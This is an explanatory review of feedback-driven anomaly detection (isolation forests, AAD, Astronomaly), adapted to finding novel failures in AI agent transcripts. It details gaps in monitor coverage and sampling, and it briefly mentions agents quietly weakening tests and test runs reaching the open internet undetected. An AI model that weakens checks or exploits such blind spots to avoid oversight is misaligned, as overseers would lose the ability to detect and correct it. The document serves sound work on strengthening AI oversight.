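# Learning from reviewers' interest labels to find new kinds of failure in AI agent logs

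## The review problem and the feedback loop

Human-in-the-loop anomaly detection methods find rare and worthwhile items in collections too large for people to read. An algorithm first ranks the items by how unusual they are. A person then inspects the top of the list and marks each item as worth attention or not, and the algorithm uses those verdicts to rerank the rest. Astronomers use these methods to look for strange objects in sky surveys, security analysts to look for intrusions, and fraud investigators to look for new kinds of theft.

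AI agents now pose a similar problem. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Each run produces a transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. Some transcripts may contain kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought to look for.

### How little people read

The companies that build the most capable agents also run many of them in-house. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, states that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside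 frontier labs*, and people review about 50, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). If the two documents describe the same stream of work, people review one transcript for every 2,000 flagged. The monitors flag only one or two in every thousand transcripts, so the weekly total is 50 to 100 million, and people read 0.0001% of them or less.

OpenAI sent a somewhat larger share of runs for review. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's March 2026 description of its monitoring that the share was between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs, which corresponds to about 1,000 runs out of tens of millions.

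Hiring more reviewers would only partly solve the problem. At ten minutes a transcript, reading all of Anthropic's flags would take about 16,700 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than 400 people, and they still wouldn't see anything the monitors didn't flag. The monitors also don't cover all traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, lists the shares of internal traffic that two of them process. One covers all extended reasoning from common agent scaffolds (the software that wraps a model so that it can act). The other covers 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding scaffolds, 0.2% of other programmatic traffic with tool use, and about 0.02% of the remainder. If the company draws its 0.2% sample at random, a failure that occurred ten times in that traffic would have about a 2% chance of reaching the monitor at least once.

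### Known and novel failures

All of these monitors, whether rules, classifiers or language models, are supervised, meaning that someone specified in advance what misbehavior they should detect. A rule matches a fixed pattern, such as a command that deletes a folder of security keys, and misses the same act in a different form. A classifier learns a boundary between good and bad runs from labeled examples. A new kind of run can fall on either side of that boundary, because the classifier learned from no examples like it.

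A language model with written instructions is more flexible. It can flag conduct that the instructions describe only loosely, and it will presumably catch some failures that their writer never pictured, but it also raises false alarms. According to rud.is, Anthropic uses a second automated stage to filter out false positives before anything reaches a person. Whoever designs that stage has to decide in advance what a false positive looks like, so it could discard a strange but serious transcript that the model had flagged. The classifiers that companies use to block risky actions are more clearly limited, since they stop only what someone has defined as risky, as Pistillo and colleagues point out.

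A novel failure, then, is misbehavior of a kind for which no rule, classifier or reviewer instruction yet exists. Once somebody has described the failure, engineers can write a rule for it and search the old logs, and the number of logs is no longer much of an obstacle. Anthropic did this in 2026 after learning that some of its test runs had reached the open internet. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for public network addresses and similar signs, narrowed them to 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. The search worked because the investigators already knew what to look for. Before that, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, one such incident had gone undetected for about three months.

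The flag counts therefore measure how much known or apparent misbehavior the monitors detect. They don't estimate what is in the other 998 or 999 of every thousand transcripts.

### Scoring oddity without labels

One way to avoid needing a description is to look for whatever is unusual. An anomaly score measures how different an item is from the rest of the data, and an algorithm can compute it without labels. The algorithm works on features, the numbers that represent each item. For a transcript, these might be its length and its counts of tool calls and error messages, or an embedding, a set of several hundred numbers that a neural network produces from the text.

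Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It is one of the most widely used ways to compute such a score, and some later methods that learn from an analyst's labels re-weight its parts. The algorithm relies on the observation that random cuts through the data separate an unusual item from its neighbors sooner than they separate an ordinary one. It builds each tree as follows.

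1. Draw a random sample of n items from the collection. The usual choice is n = 256.
2. Pick one feature at random, and pick a cut point at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the sample.
3. Send the items below the cut down one branch and the rest down the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside each branch until every item is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit, which for 256 items is eight cuts.

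If five transcripts have 10, 11, 12, 13 and 60 tool calls, the first cut falls at random between 10 and 60. Any cut between 13 and 60 separates the 60-call transcript from the rest, which happens 47 times in 50. A single cut can't isolate the 12-call transcript, because some transcripts have fewer calls and others have more.

The number of cuts that an item x passes through before it reaches the end of its branch is its path length, h(x). A single tree gives a noisy answer, so the algorithm builds many of them, typically 100, and takes the average, E[h(x)]. It then compares this average with c(n), the mean path length to expect in a random tree on n items:

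c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here H(n − 1) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1). For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12, so c is about 12.24 − 1.99 = 10.25. The algorithm uses the same formula when a branch reaches the depth limit with several items still together. If five items remain after eight cuts, it adds c(5), about 2.57, and records a path length of 10.57 for each item.

The anomaly score is

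s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

An item whose mean path equals c(n) scores exactly 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the mean path shrinks toward zero. With n = 256, an item with a mean path of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.25), or about 0.76, while one with a mean path of 10 scores about 0.51 and looks ordinary.

The score doesn't show why an item was easy to isolate. An agent that attacked another company's server and one that printed the same error ten thousand times could both score 0.76. The score also depends heavily on the features, so whoever chooses them also decides, perhaps unintentionally, which failures can look odd. If a transcript is unusual in only one of 500 features, each cut has a one in 500 chance of using that feature, and a path of eight cuts has about a 1.6% chance of using it at all. A failure that shows up in only one feature will therefore score much like everything else.

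### Why odd items are mostly dull

In *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (2004), Pelleg and Moore use rough numbers to illustrate how few unusual observations are useful. In their example, an astronomer has to sift through a large set of sky-survey images. Current theory explains 99.9% of the objects well. Of the rest, 99% are "boring anomalies", which look strange because of a faulty sensor or an error in the image-processing software. Only 1% of the anomalies, or 0.001% of all objects, deserve telescope time.

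In this illustrative example, a million objects would contain 1,000 anomalies, ten of them useful. An astronomer who inspected 50 objects at random from the full million would almost certainly find nothing useful. If a perfect anomaly detector first narrowed the field to the 1,000 anomalies, the same 50 inspections would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one useful object. That is a huge improvement, but typically 49 or 50 of the inspected objects would still not be useful.

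Much of the junk in the astronomical survey data came from the instrument. Bright stars produced diffraction spikes, and passing satellites left trails across the image. An item that looks odd because of the instrument or software, rather than the thing under study, is called an artefact. The likely counterparts in agent transcripts are logs that broke off halfway, tools that returned garbage, and scheduled jobs that sent the same prompt hundreds of times. Harmless rarities, such as a task in an uncommon programming language, would add to the junk. This list is inferred from how agents work, and the share of junk in transcripts could be higher or lower than in the survey data.

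### The feedback loop

People recognize a diffraction spike at a glance, and after the third one they would like the software to stop showing them. The feedback loop is a way to arrange that. In its general form, with agent transcripts as the items, it runs like this:

1. Turn every transcript into features.
2. Compute an anomaly score for each transcript and sort the collection by it.
3. Show a reviewer the items at the top, as many as the review budget allows (the number that people can inspect in a given period). Some designs reserve part of the budget for exploration, that is, for items that the current ranking does not favor.
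4. Record an interest label for each item: the reviewer's verdict, as yes or no or on a scale, on whether it is worth attention.
5. Fit a model to the labels and the features together, and use it to rank the remaining transcripts again.
6. Go back to step 3, and continue until the budget runs out.

This is a form of active learning, a kind of training in which the algorithm chooses the items that a person labels next. The technique was already established in 2004, when Pelleg and Moore applied it to data in which the classes of interest are extremely rare. They found that the usual rules for choosing items in step 3 often failed on such data.

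They used a mixture model, which treats the data as a sum of overlapping clusters, called components. The density at a point x is p(x) = Σ w_c p_c(x), where w_c is the share of the data in component c and p_c(x) is that component's density at x. Fitting the model also estimates the probability that each item belongs to each component. When the expert labels an item, the procedure fixes that item's probability at one for the component that matches the label and at zero for the others, then refits the model.

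The most obvious selection rule is to show the expert the items with the lowest p(x), those the model explains worst, but this can be slow to find a new kind of item. Pelleg and Moore showed this with a small artificial example of 2,000 points in the shape of an X and 100 points in a small circle. When the model has two components, the fitting procedure places one along each arm of the X and absorbs the circle into one of them. The 35 points with the lowest p(x) are then at the tips of the arms. The expert labels them, the procedure refits the model, and the next batch also comes from the tips. The expert would see the circle only after labeling all the outliers. Its points are of a different kind from the rest, but they sit close together in a fairly dense region, so none of them looks unusual.

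Another standard rule picks the items the model is least certain about. It computes the entropy of each item's membership probabilities and shows the expert the items with the highest entropy. On simulated data, this did worse than choosing at random. The paper's explanation is that entropy is high when several existing components fit an item about equally well, and such an item rarely belongs to an undiscovered class. This result is important for anyone looking for new kinds of failure.

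The paper's own rule, interleaving, drops the weights w_c. For each component, it lists the items that belong mainly to that component, worst-fitting first. It then takes the top item from each list in turn. An extra "background" component, which spreads evenly over the whole space to absorb noise, contributes 20 items per cycle. In the X-and-circle example, two of the selected points fall inside the circle, and labeling those two is enough for the next fit to classify every point correctly. The paper gives an intuition for the rule but no theoretical justification, and tests it on simulated and real data.

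| Data | Records | Classes | Smallest class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clusters | 10,000 | 10, plus noise | each class half the size of the one before | Interleaving reached every class within five rounds of 50 labels; choosing uncertain items did worse than chance |
| Shuttle | 43,500 | 7 | 0.01% | Interleaving took 5 rounds to reach every class; lowest likelihood took 11 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 20 | 0.34% | Random choice was the best long-run strategy |
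| KDD | 50,000 | 19 | 0.002% | Interleaving tied with a merged list of unlikely and uncertain items; lowest likelihood did poorly |
| Southern galaxy catalogue | 1,439,526 | 7 | 0.002% | About 250 labels before a member of the smallest class appeared |

The smallest class in the galaxy catalogue had 24 members among 1.4 million objects. The rank to first hit is the number of items a reviewer inspects, in the order given, before reaching the first confirmed case. For that class, the expected rank is about 57,600 in random order. The loop reduced it to about 250, which would take five weeks at 50 reviews a week.

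There are reasons to discount this before applying it to agents. The experiments simulated experts by looking up each item's correct class, so the "reviewer" never hesitated or made a mistake. Pelleg and Moore also assumed that a person can generalize from a single example to a whole class, and scored each method by how soon it showed one member of every class. A reviewer may well notice an unusually shaped galaxy at first sight but may miss an agent quietly weakening a test, in which case ranking that transcript highly doesn't help. The abalone result is another reason for caution, because none of the selection rules beat chance over the long run on that very noisy data.

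*Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell, 2007) presents a method for finding rare classes that starts with no labeled examples. The method looks for places where the local density of the data changes abruptly, assuming that the majority class's density varies smoothly and a rare class forms a tight clump. One of the paper's motivating examples is a new pattern of financial fraud among legitimate transactions. A novel agent failure could plausibly form a similar clump if many copies of one model hit on the same trick.

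The kind of label also matters. In Pelleg and Moore's system, experts sorted items into named classes, and could add, split or delete classes as they went. Users seemed to find this easier than giving a plain verdict, and were frustrated when they had to mark an anomaly as bad without being able to explain why. The loop's stated aim was to bring up an anomaly "of a whole new category" as soon as possible. Replacing the classes with a simple interesting-or-not label can change what the search is for, even though such a label is technically a special case that the same software can handle, as the paper says. An algorithm can use named classes to identify the kinds of item people have already recognized and look elsewhere, whereas the natural use of interest labels is to find more of what people liked.

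Learning what a reviewer finds interesting could help or hinder the search for new kinds of failure. If the reviewer rejects a few broken logs and repetitive scheduled jobs, whole families of such artefacts fall in the ranking, and transcripts that nobody has examined take their places. But if the reviewer marks one striking failure as interesting, its near relatives take those places instead. And if the reviewer says "no" to a new kind of failure because it looked harmless, everything that resembles it falls too. The help and the harm both come from the same update in step 5. Which of them dominates probably depends on the data, the selection rule and the person giving the labels. The fields that have run such loops on real collections are the place to look for an answer.

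## Security logs: re-weighting detectors from an analyst's verdicts

Security teams face a similar problem. A large company's computers can produce tens of millions of log lines a day, attacks make up a tiny fraction of them, and attackers keep changing their methods. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built several systems that learn from an analyst's yes-or-no verdicts and tested them on public data sets, staged attacks and logs from working networks.

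### Active Anomaly Discovery

Most of these systems build on Active Anomaly Discovery (AAD), which Das, Wong and colleagues introduced in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (2016). AAD starts from an ensemble, a large collection of simple detectors whose scores the software averages. Only some of the detectors respond to things the analyst cares about, so AAD uses the analyst's verdicts to change how much each one counts, without changing the detectors themselves.

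In the 2016 version, each detector was a histogram of the data along one random direction. In 2017, Das, Wong and colleagues applied the method to isolation forests in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*. Isolation forests score an item by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from the rest. Each leaf (the end of a branch) acts as a detector for the small region of the data it encloses. Astronomers now use the same algorithm on telescope data, as *SNAD* (2026) describes. With leaves as the detectors, the algorithm works as follows.

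1. Build the forest once. A hundred trees typically have 4,000 to 7,000 leaves in total.
2. Turn every leaf into a feature. If an item ends up in a leaf, its value for that feature is minus the leaf's depth, and otherwise zero. Each item therefore has 100 nonzero values, one per tree.
3. Score each item with a weighted sum, w·z, where z is the item's list of values and w is the list of weights. With equal weights, the ranking is the same as the ordinary isolation forest's.
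4. Show the analyst the highest-scoring item that has no label yet, and record the verdict: anomaly or ordinary.
5. Compute new weights from all the verdicts so far, and return to step 3.

The learning happens in step 5. Let q be the score at a chosen quantile of the current ranking. Das and colleagues set the quantile at 3%, so q separates the top 3% of items from the rest. The new weights should keep confirmed anomalies at or above q and rejected items below it. Leaving out one minor pair of terms, AAD picks the w that minimizes

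(C/|A|) Σ_A max(0, q − w·z) + (1/|N|) Σ_N max(0, w·z − q) + ‖w − w₀‖²

A is the set of confirmed anomalies, N is the set of rejected items, and w₀ is the list of equal starting weights. The first term adds a penalty for each confirmed anomaly that falls below the threshold, and the second adds one for each rejected item above it. C is 100, so the penalty for losing a confirmed anomaly is far larger than the penalty for keeping a false alarm. The last term penalizes moving far from the starting weights, which already give a reasonably good detector.

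The omitted terms compare each labeled item with the threshold item's score under the new weights instead of the old ones. In the 2017 paper, they count for a thousandth as much. Das and colleagues warn that making this factor very large would concentrate the search on regions where the analyst has already found anomalies.

To see what one verdict does, consider three leaves of a single tree, A, B and C, at depths 4, 5 and 6, with every weight set to 1. (The software rescales the weights to unit length, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Items in the three leaves score −4, −5 and −6. Suppose the threshold item is in C, so q = −6.

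The top item, in leaf A, is a backup server that logs in to hundreds of machines every night, and the analyst rejects it. Its score of −4 is 2 above the threshold of −6, so the loss is 2. Each unit added to A's weight lowers the score by 4, while the penalty (w_A − 1)² is still small. The sum of loss and penalty is therefore smallest when the score reaches the threshold, where −4w_A = −6. This gives w_A = 1.5 and a penalty of 0.25. Leaf A now scores −6, so the analyst next sees an item from B, which scores −5.

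Every other item in leaf A also falls, although nobody has looked at it. With a hundred trees the effect is weaker, because two items that share a leaf in one tree may be far apart in another.

If the analyst had confirmed the item, the weights would have stayed the same, since its score was already above the threshold q. A confirmation affects the weights only later, when rejections of similar items would otherwise pull the confirmed item's score below q. Early weight changes in this version of the method therefore come mostly from rejections.

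Das and colleagues tested the tree version on eight public data sets with a simulated analyst, who inspected 60 items in the smaller sets and 100 in the larger ones. Feedback never reduced the number of anomalies found and sometimes doubled it. Giving features to the junctions inside each tree as well as to the leaves helped only slightly.

### A simpler update

AAD solves a new optimization problem after every verdict and has several settings to choose. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) replaced this with a one-line update. It gives every branch e of every tree a weight w_e, which starts at 1. An item's score is minus the total weight of the branches it passes along, so a lower total means a more anomalous item.

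After each verdict, set y = +1 if the analyst confirmed the item and y = −1 if the analyst rejected it. The linear loss is y times the cost of the item's path. Its gradient is y for each branch on that path and zero for all the others, so the update is

θ_e ← θ_e − ηy, and w_e = max(0, θ_e)

for the branches on the path only. Here θ_e is a running total that starts at 1, and η is the learning rate, which was 1 in all the main experiments.

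In the earlier example, the paths to A, B and C have total weights of 4, 5 and 6. Suppose B shares its first two branches with A, and C shares none. If the analyst rejects the item in A, every branch on its path goes from 1 to 2. The totals become 8 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so C moves to the top. If the analyst confirms the item, those branches drop to 0 instead, and the totals become 0, 3 and 6. Everything in leaf A then has the highest possible score in that tree, and B's score rises too. Unlike AAD, this method immediately raises the scores of items that resemble a confirmed one.

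A second version, the log-likelihood loss, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one over the whole collection, so lowering one item's probability raises others'. This version takes more computation because every update depends on all the items.

On six data sets from the AAD papers, both versions found more anomalies than the tree form of AAD on three, about as many on two and slightly fewer on one. Feedback sometimes more than doubled the rate of discovery compared with an ordinary isolation forest. On six families of benchmarks, each with 120 to 300 data sets, the log-likelihood version did at least as well as AAD on all six and better on at least four. The method's main advantages over AAD are simplicity and speed. Its advantage in finding anomalies is modest, and a later comparison by the AAD group found the linear version and AAD about equal on most data sets.

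Siddiqui and colleagues also tried the method on logs from a US defense research exercise. A red team, hired to play the attacker, broke into three computers using methods and timing that the researchers didn't know. The researchers scored every process, file and network connection on each machine. They later used the red team's account of what it did to simulate an analyst. The table gives the average rank to first hit. The random-order column is calculated from the published counts.

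| Computer | Items | Malicious | Random order | No feedback | Linear loss | Log-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | 137,000 | 42 | about 3,200 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| Host 2 | 372,000 | 51 | about 7,200 | 61.8 | 8.1 | 32.2 |
| Host 3 | 78,000 | 51 | about 1,500 | 41.4 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

The anomaly score alone did most of the narrowing, and feedback then shortened the remaining list by a factor of 2 to 16. Every label before the first hit is a rejection, so all of that improvement came from rejections. On Host 1, an average of fewer than two rejections cleared about 40 false alarms, presumably because most of them were near copies of one another. This is good evidence that a few rejections can help an analyst reach a real problem sooner.

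The simulated analyst recognized every malicious item it was shown, though, and the features drew on 20 sets of statistics that security experts had thought might be useful. Many of the attackers' processes and files also behaved normally and stayed low in the ranking. The detector gave investigators a starting point, but they would still have to trace the rest of the attack.

### Why they ask about the top item

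These methods all show the analyst the item with the highest score, because they aim to show as many real anomalies as possible within the review budget. Labeling an item that is unlikely to be an anomaly partly wastes that budget. Ordinary active learning uses labels to train an accurate classifier, so there it makes sense to ask about the items that would improve the classifier most.

Das, Islam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* that the top-ranked item is also informative. Because anomalies are rare, the boundary between them and ordinary items runs close to the top of the ranking. The top item is therefore both the most likely anomaly and one whose label is uncertain. If the analyst confirms it, they have found an anomaly, and if they reject it, their verdict helps locate the boundary.

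Good starting weights matter because they reduce the number of labels needed to find the first anomalies. If a share p of the top-ranked items are anomalies, the chance of seeing at least one in n labels is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, an analyst needs 29 labels when p = 10%, compared with 299 when drawing at random from data with 1% anomalies. In the experiments, random starting weights wasted labels on finding the first few anomalies, and equal weights largely avoided this.

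The paper's formal proof covers a simplified case with two detectors, in which the anomalies cluster around a single direction in the space of scores. It does not cover a second kind of anomaly in a different direction. Asking about the top item can be the best way to collect many anomalies but a poor way to collect many kinds. Pelleg and Moore had already found that going straight down the list of least likely items could be slow to reach new classes.

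One remedy is to show the analyst several dissimilar items at once. The method in Das and colleagues takes the ten top-ranked items, finds the most compact set of leaf regions that covers them all, and picks three items whose regions overlap least. On most data sets, this showed the analyst more distinct classes than picking the top three, or three at random from the top ten. It found about as many anomalies as the standard method on the representative data sets that the paper plots. Choosing for variety therefore seems to sacrifice few anomalies, at least within the top ten. The method can't pick an item ranked ten-thousandth, because it chooses only from those ten.

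The same paper deals with drift, meaning gradual or sudden change in what ordinary data look like. For each tree, the software compares the share of items that fall in each leaf with the share when it built the tree. To estimate how much difference to expect by chance, it repeatedly splits a single batch of data in half at random and compares the halves. If at least 10% of the trees show more change than 95% of those chance comparisons, it replaces those trees with new ones grown on the new data.

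On a forest-cover data set with substantial drift, this method found 80% of the anomalies with 3,000 labels. Replacing a fixed share of trees each time found 63% to 78%. On two other data sets, the best fixed share did slightly better, but an analyst wouldn't know that share in advance.

Discarding a tree also discards its learned weights, so some of the analyst's past work is lost. A company that released a new agent model every few months would probably lose work this way regularly. The streaming version also keeps only the most anomalous items in memory, so later changes to the weights can't recover a failure that looked ordinary when it arrived.

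### Two trials on company logs

AI2, a system from MIT and the security company PatternEx, adds a separate model that learns from the analyst's verdicts. The paper *AI2* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) reports a test on three months of logs from a large online platform, totalling 3.6 billion lines. The system reduced these to 24 numbers per user per day, such as how much the user had spent and whether they had changed a password. It ranked users once by their average score from three outlier detectors, and again using a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) trained on past verdicts. Each day's list took half its entries from each ranking.

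Half the list comes from the outlier detectors, so it always includes some exploration, however highly the classifier scores known attacks.

In the twelfth and last week, with a budget of 200 items a day, AI2 detected 86.8% of reported attacks and the outlier detectors alone detected 7.9%. The weekly rates imply that AI2 caught 33 of 38 attacks that week and the outlier detectors caught 3. Over all twelve weeks, at 100 items a day, AI2 caught 143 of 318 attacks and the outlier detectors 42.

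In the last week, the false-positive rate, or the share of legitimate users who appeared on the list, was 4.4%. The outlier detectors reached a detection rate of 73.7% only with 1,000 items a day and a false-positive rate above 22%. Even at 4.4%, an analyst who inspected 200 items on each of seven days would have seen almost 1,400 false alarms along with the 33 attacks.

The trial simulated the analyst using the company's record of reported attacks. The paper concludes that the system "learns to defend against unseen attacks". These attacks were new to the classifier, but the company had already identified them. The evaluation treated any unreported attack as legitimate activity, so if AI2 had found a novel one, the evaluation would have counted the detection as a false positive.

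*Detecting Cyber Attacks Using Anomaly Detection with Explanations and Expert Feedback* (Siddiqui, Stokes and colleagues, 2019) describes a smaller study at Microsoft that used a real analyst. The researchers collected two weeks of network activity from more than two million computers and counted 23 kinds of event, mostly logins and remote connections, in half-hour windows. This gave about 300 million records for an isolation forest to rank.

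Each of the 1,000 most anomalous records came with an explanation. The software found the single feature that made the record look most anomalous, then the feature that added most to the first, and then a third. One explanation listed 79 failed network logins and 145 incoming remote-desktop connections in half an hour, which came from an attacker guessing passwords. The explanations showed the analyst where to begin, but the study had no comparison group without them, so it didn't measure how much time they saved.

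The analyst could investigate only about 20 cases a week, and the researchers updated the weights after each batch using the linear loss. In the first batch, the analyst confirmed one attack and rejected 11 cases. The second batch contained nine attacks and four false alarms, and the third contained 20 attacks and no false alarms. The loop had become extremely good at finding one kind of attack, since all 20 were password-guessing attempts against remote-desktop connections.

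The researchers then restarted from the original model and labeled all the confirmed attacks as false positives. This pushed the password-guessing down the list along with the real false alarms. The next three batches contained zero, one and two attacks, among 50 false alarms. They also revealed a different kind of attack, port scanning, in which an intruder probes computers for ways in.

In the first three batches, 30 of the 45 cases with a clear verdict were attacks, compared with only three of 53 in the second three. This gives a rough estimate of how much the hit rate falls when an analyst looks for something different, although one analyst and six batches are too few for a precise one. An analyst who cared mainly about the hit rate would have stopped after the first round and missed the port scanning.

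The trick also required the analyst to label real attacks as false alarms on purpose. A new attack that resembled password-guessing would have dropped in the ranking along with them. Named classes, as in Pelleg and Moore's system, would let the analyst mark an attack as real but already familiar.

### What the benchmarks count

Security professionals already knew about password-guessing and port scanning, and the public benchmarks are even less like real discovery. Their makers took data sets with known classes and labelled some of those classes as anomalies. In the abalone data, shellfish with 3 or 21 growth rings are anomalies, and those with 8, 9 or 10 are ordinary. In the network-intrusion data, the anomalies are two known types of attack. The simulated analyst's verdicts are copied from these labels, so they are always correct.

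The score is the total number of anomalies found, of any type. A method that found 50 port scans would beat one that found 30 port scans and five attacks of a type nobody had seen before. The results therefore show that feedback helps find anomalies of already labeled types faster. They don't show that it helps an analyst find new types, and a method could score well while finding fewer types.

*Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), a study of detectors for auditors, notes the same gap. It reports that no known work has measured whether learning from such labels widens the range of anomaly types on a review list or only adds more of the types already found. The diverse-batch experiment came close because it counted classes, but every method in it used feedback. A direct test would count the distinct types found with and without feedback, for the same number of inspections.

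Two other experiments in Das and colleagues suggest how such a test might turn out. When the simulated analyst confirmed only one of the two anomaly classes in the abalone data, that class moved up the ranking. The same happened with two of the three anomaly classes in a data set on yeast proteins. In the third class, one tight group rose quickly, but the other members were scattered among ordinary items. Confirming one of them did little for the rest, and rejecting an ordinary item pushed down any anomaly close to it. After a while, the plain isolation forest had found more of that class than the method with feedback.

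A novel agent failure could easily look like that third class. A run in which an agent quietly weakens a test but otherwise works normally would resemble thousands of harmless coding runs, and each "no" to one of those would slightly lower its score. No choice of weights fully solves this. Das and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the designer has to find features that distinguish an adversary's actions from the ordinary activity they imitate.

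### Security operations in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies from working security teams have not closed the gap. Ndichu and Ozawa (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications from 2015 to 2026 and found persistent weaknesses in evaluation and in testing under real operating conditions.

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) measured the effect of analysts' labels in a trial on detecting reverse shells, in which a compromised computer opens a connection to the attacker and accepts commands over it. The trial compared two models that started from the same data. One stayed fixed after its initial training, and the other retrained every day on the accumulated results of investigations. Both found the same 43 true cases, and the retrained model found ten more. Of the false alarms raised by only one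 model, 86 came from the fixed model and nine from the retrained one. Feedback clearly helped, but the trial covered only one attack technique, which the team had chosen in advance.

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) compared several ranking methods on 74,909 alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications company, each with an analyst's verdict. The alert's category, which a fixed rule assigns, predicted the verdicts almost perfectly. It ranked a randomly chosen real threat above a randomly chosen harmless alert 99.5% of the time. The study didn't test a feedback loop, but its data show what such a loop would have to learn from.

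The analysts may have been right to trust the category. But if the rules' maintainers revise them based on what analysts usually escalate, past verdicts shape the categories, which then shape new verdicts. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend checking for this before relying on such a system. A system trained on verdicts like these would mostly learn the existing rules, and a new kind of attack in a category that analysts habitually dismiss would stay near the bottom of the ranking.

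The choice of features mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With seven hand-made features, including the category, an isolation forest ranked a threat above a harmless alert 71% of the time. Without the category, this fell to 41%, which is worse than chance. With a 128-number embedding in place of the hand-made features, it was 51%. The embedding came from security software, not a language model, so the result may not carry over to transcripts. Still, an isolation forest won't necessarily work on whatever embedding is available.

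In the same study, four analysts re-examined some of the alerts without knowing how the software had selected them. On the comparison set, the share of escalated alerts that were real threats ranged from 14% to 80% depending on the reviewer, and agreement between reviewers was no better than chance. AAD and its successors treat every verdict as correct, so with reviewers this inconsistent, the weights would depend heavily on which analyst was on duty.

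## Galaxies and radio sources: learning a scientist's interest scores

Astronomers who build feedback loops expect reviewers to disagree. An engineer who maintains a telescope wants to see its artefacts, while a supernova specialist may have no use for an oddly behaving variable star, and neither is wrong. In the astronomers' software, one person therefore rates items by how interesting they are, not by whether they are truly anomalous, and the software predicts that person's ratings for the items nobody has opened.

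### Astronomaly

Lochner and Bassett (2020) presented *Astronomaly*, software that combines an anomaly score with a prediction of interest.

1. Turn each image, spectrum or brightness record into features.
2. Compute an anomaly score S for every item. The user can choose an isolation forest or the local outlier factor, which checks whether an item's surroundings in feature space are emptier than those of its neighbors.
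3. Show the user the top-ranked items and record an interest label for each, from 0 (irrelevant) to 5 (very interesting).
4. Train a random forest on the labels, and use it to predict a label U for every other item.
5. Combine U and S into a new score Ŝ, sort the items by it, and return to step 3.

The formula for the new score is

Ŝ = S · tanh(δ − 1 + arctanh(Ũ))

where Ũ = 0.1 + 0.85 · U/5 and δ = exp(α · d/d₀)

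Here d is the distance in feature space from the item to the nearest labeled one, and d₀ is the average of d over the whole data set. The setting α was 1 in the original paper. For positive inputs, tanh rises from 0 toward 1, and arctanh reverses it. At a labeled item, d is 0 and δ is 1, so the two functions cancel and the new score is S · Ũ. Far from any label, δ is large and tanh is close to 1, so the item keeps its original anomaly score.

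The table works this out for an item with an anomaly score of 4.

| Distance to the nearest labeled item | New score if predicted interest is 0 | New score if predicted interest is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.40 | 3.80 |
| Half the average | 2.54 | 3.94 |
| Average | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| Twice the average | 4.00 | 4.00 |

An odd item in an unlabeled region therefore stays near the top, even if the random forest predicts that it is dull. The reviewer will eventually see it and can reject it.

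The factor that multiplies S in the formula is always below 1, so labels can lower an item's score but never raise it. An item can move up the list only when other items' scores fall below its own, however much the reviewer liked its neighbors. An agent failure that looks ordinary to the detector would start near the bottom and probably stay there.

The protection the distance term gives depends on α. Lochner and Rudnick (2024) later ran the same method on radio images in *Astronomaly Protege* and set α to 0.1 because this worked slightly better. With that setting, the item at average distance with a predicted interest of 0 would drop from 4 to 0.81 instead of to 3.79. They measured success by how many sources the method recovered that one of them had already scored highly. This test can favor a setting that explores less, because finding anything else doesn't count.

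Lochner and Bassett tried the method on 61,578 galaxy images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies and say whether anything looks odd. They used volunteers' answers in place of a reviewer's labels on 200 images, and the method roughly doubled the number of interesting anomalies among the first 100. About two thirds of the anomalies it ranked highly were mergers, or colliding galaxies. The 21 features came from ellipses fitted to each galaxy's outline at several brightness levels. They described only shape, so the software would have missed "green pea" galaxies, a rare type known for its color.

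Astronomaly has also led to at least one discovery. In radio images from MeerKAT, a telescope in South Africa, it flagged a lopsided ring of emission that astronomers named SAURON. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026) reports that the object resembles no known source and may be the remnant of a merger between two supermassive black holes. This discovery is better evidence than any benchmark that people can find something new with such a loop. But it is a single case, and Lochner doesn't separate what the labels contributed from what the anomaly score would have found alone.

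### Protege and the Gaussian process

Protege, a later module of Astronomaly, drops the anomaly score. Lochner and Rudnick made this change because the score didn't suit their features, which came from a neural network. They trained the network without labels to give nearly the same features to rotated, zoomed or blurred copies of an image. This placed similar-looking sources close together in feature space, but the interesting groups were surrounded by ordinary ones instead of lying at the edges. When they used the older method on these features, the top 100 contained an average of 24 interesting sources with an isolation forest and 14 with the local outlier factor, while Protege's best run had 44.

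The same thing could happen with embeddings of transcripts. In the Indonesian alert data, an isolation forest on an embedding did barely better than chance.

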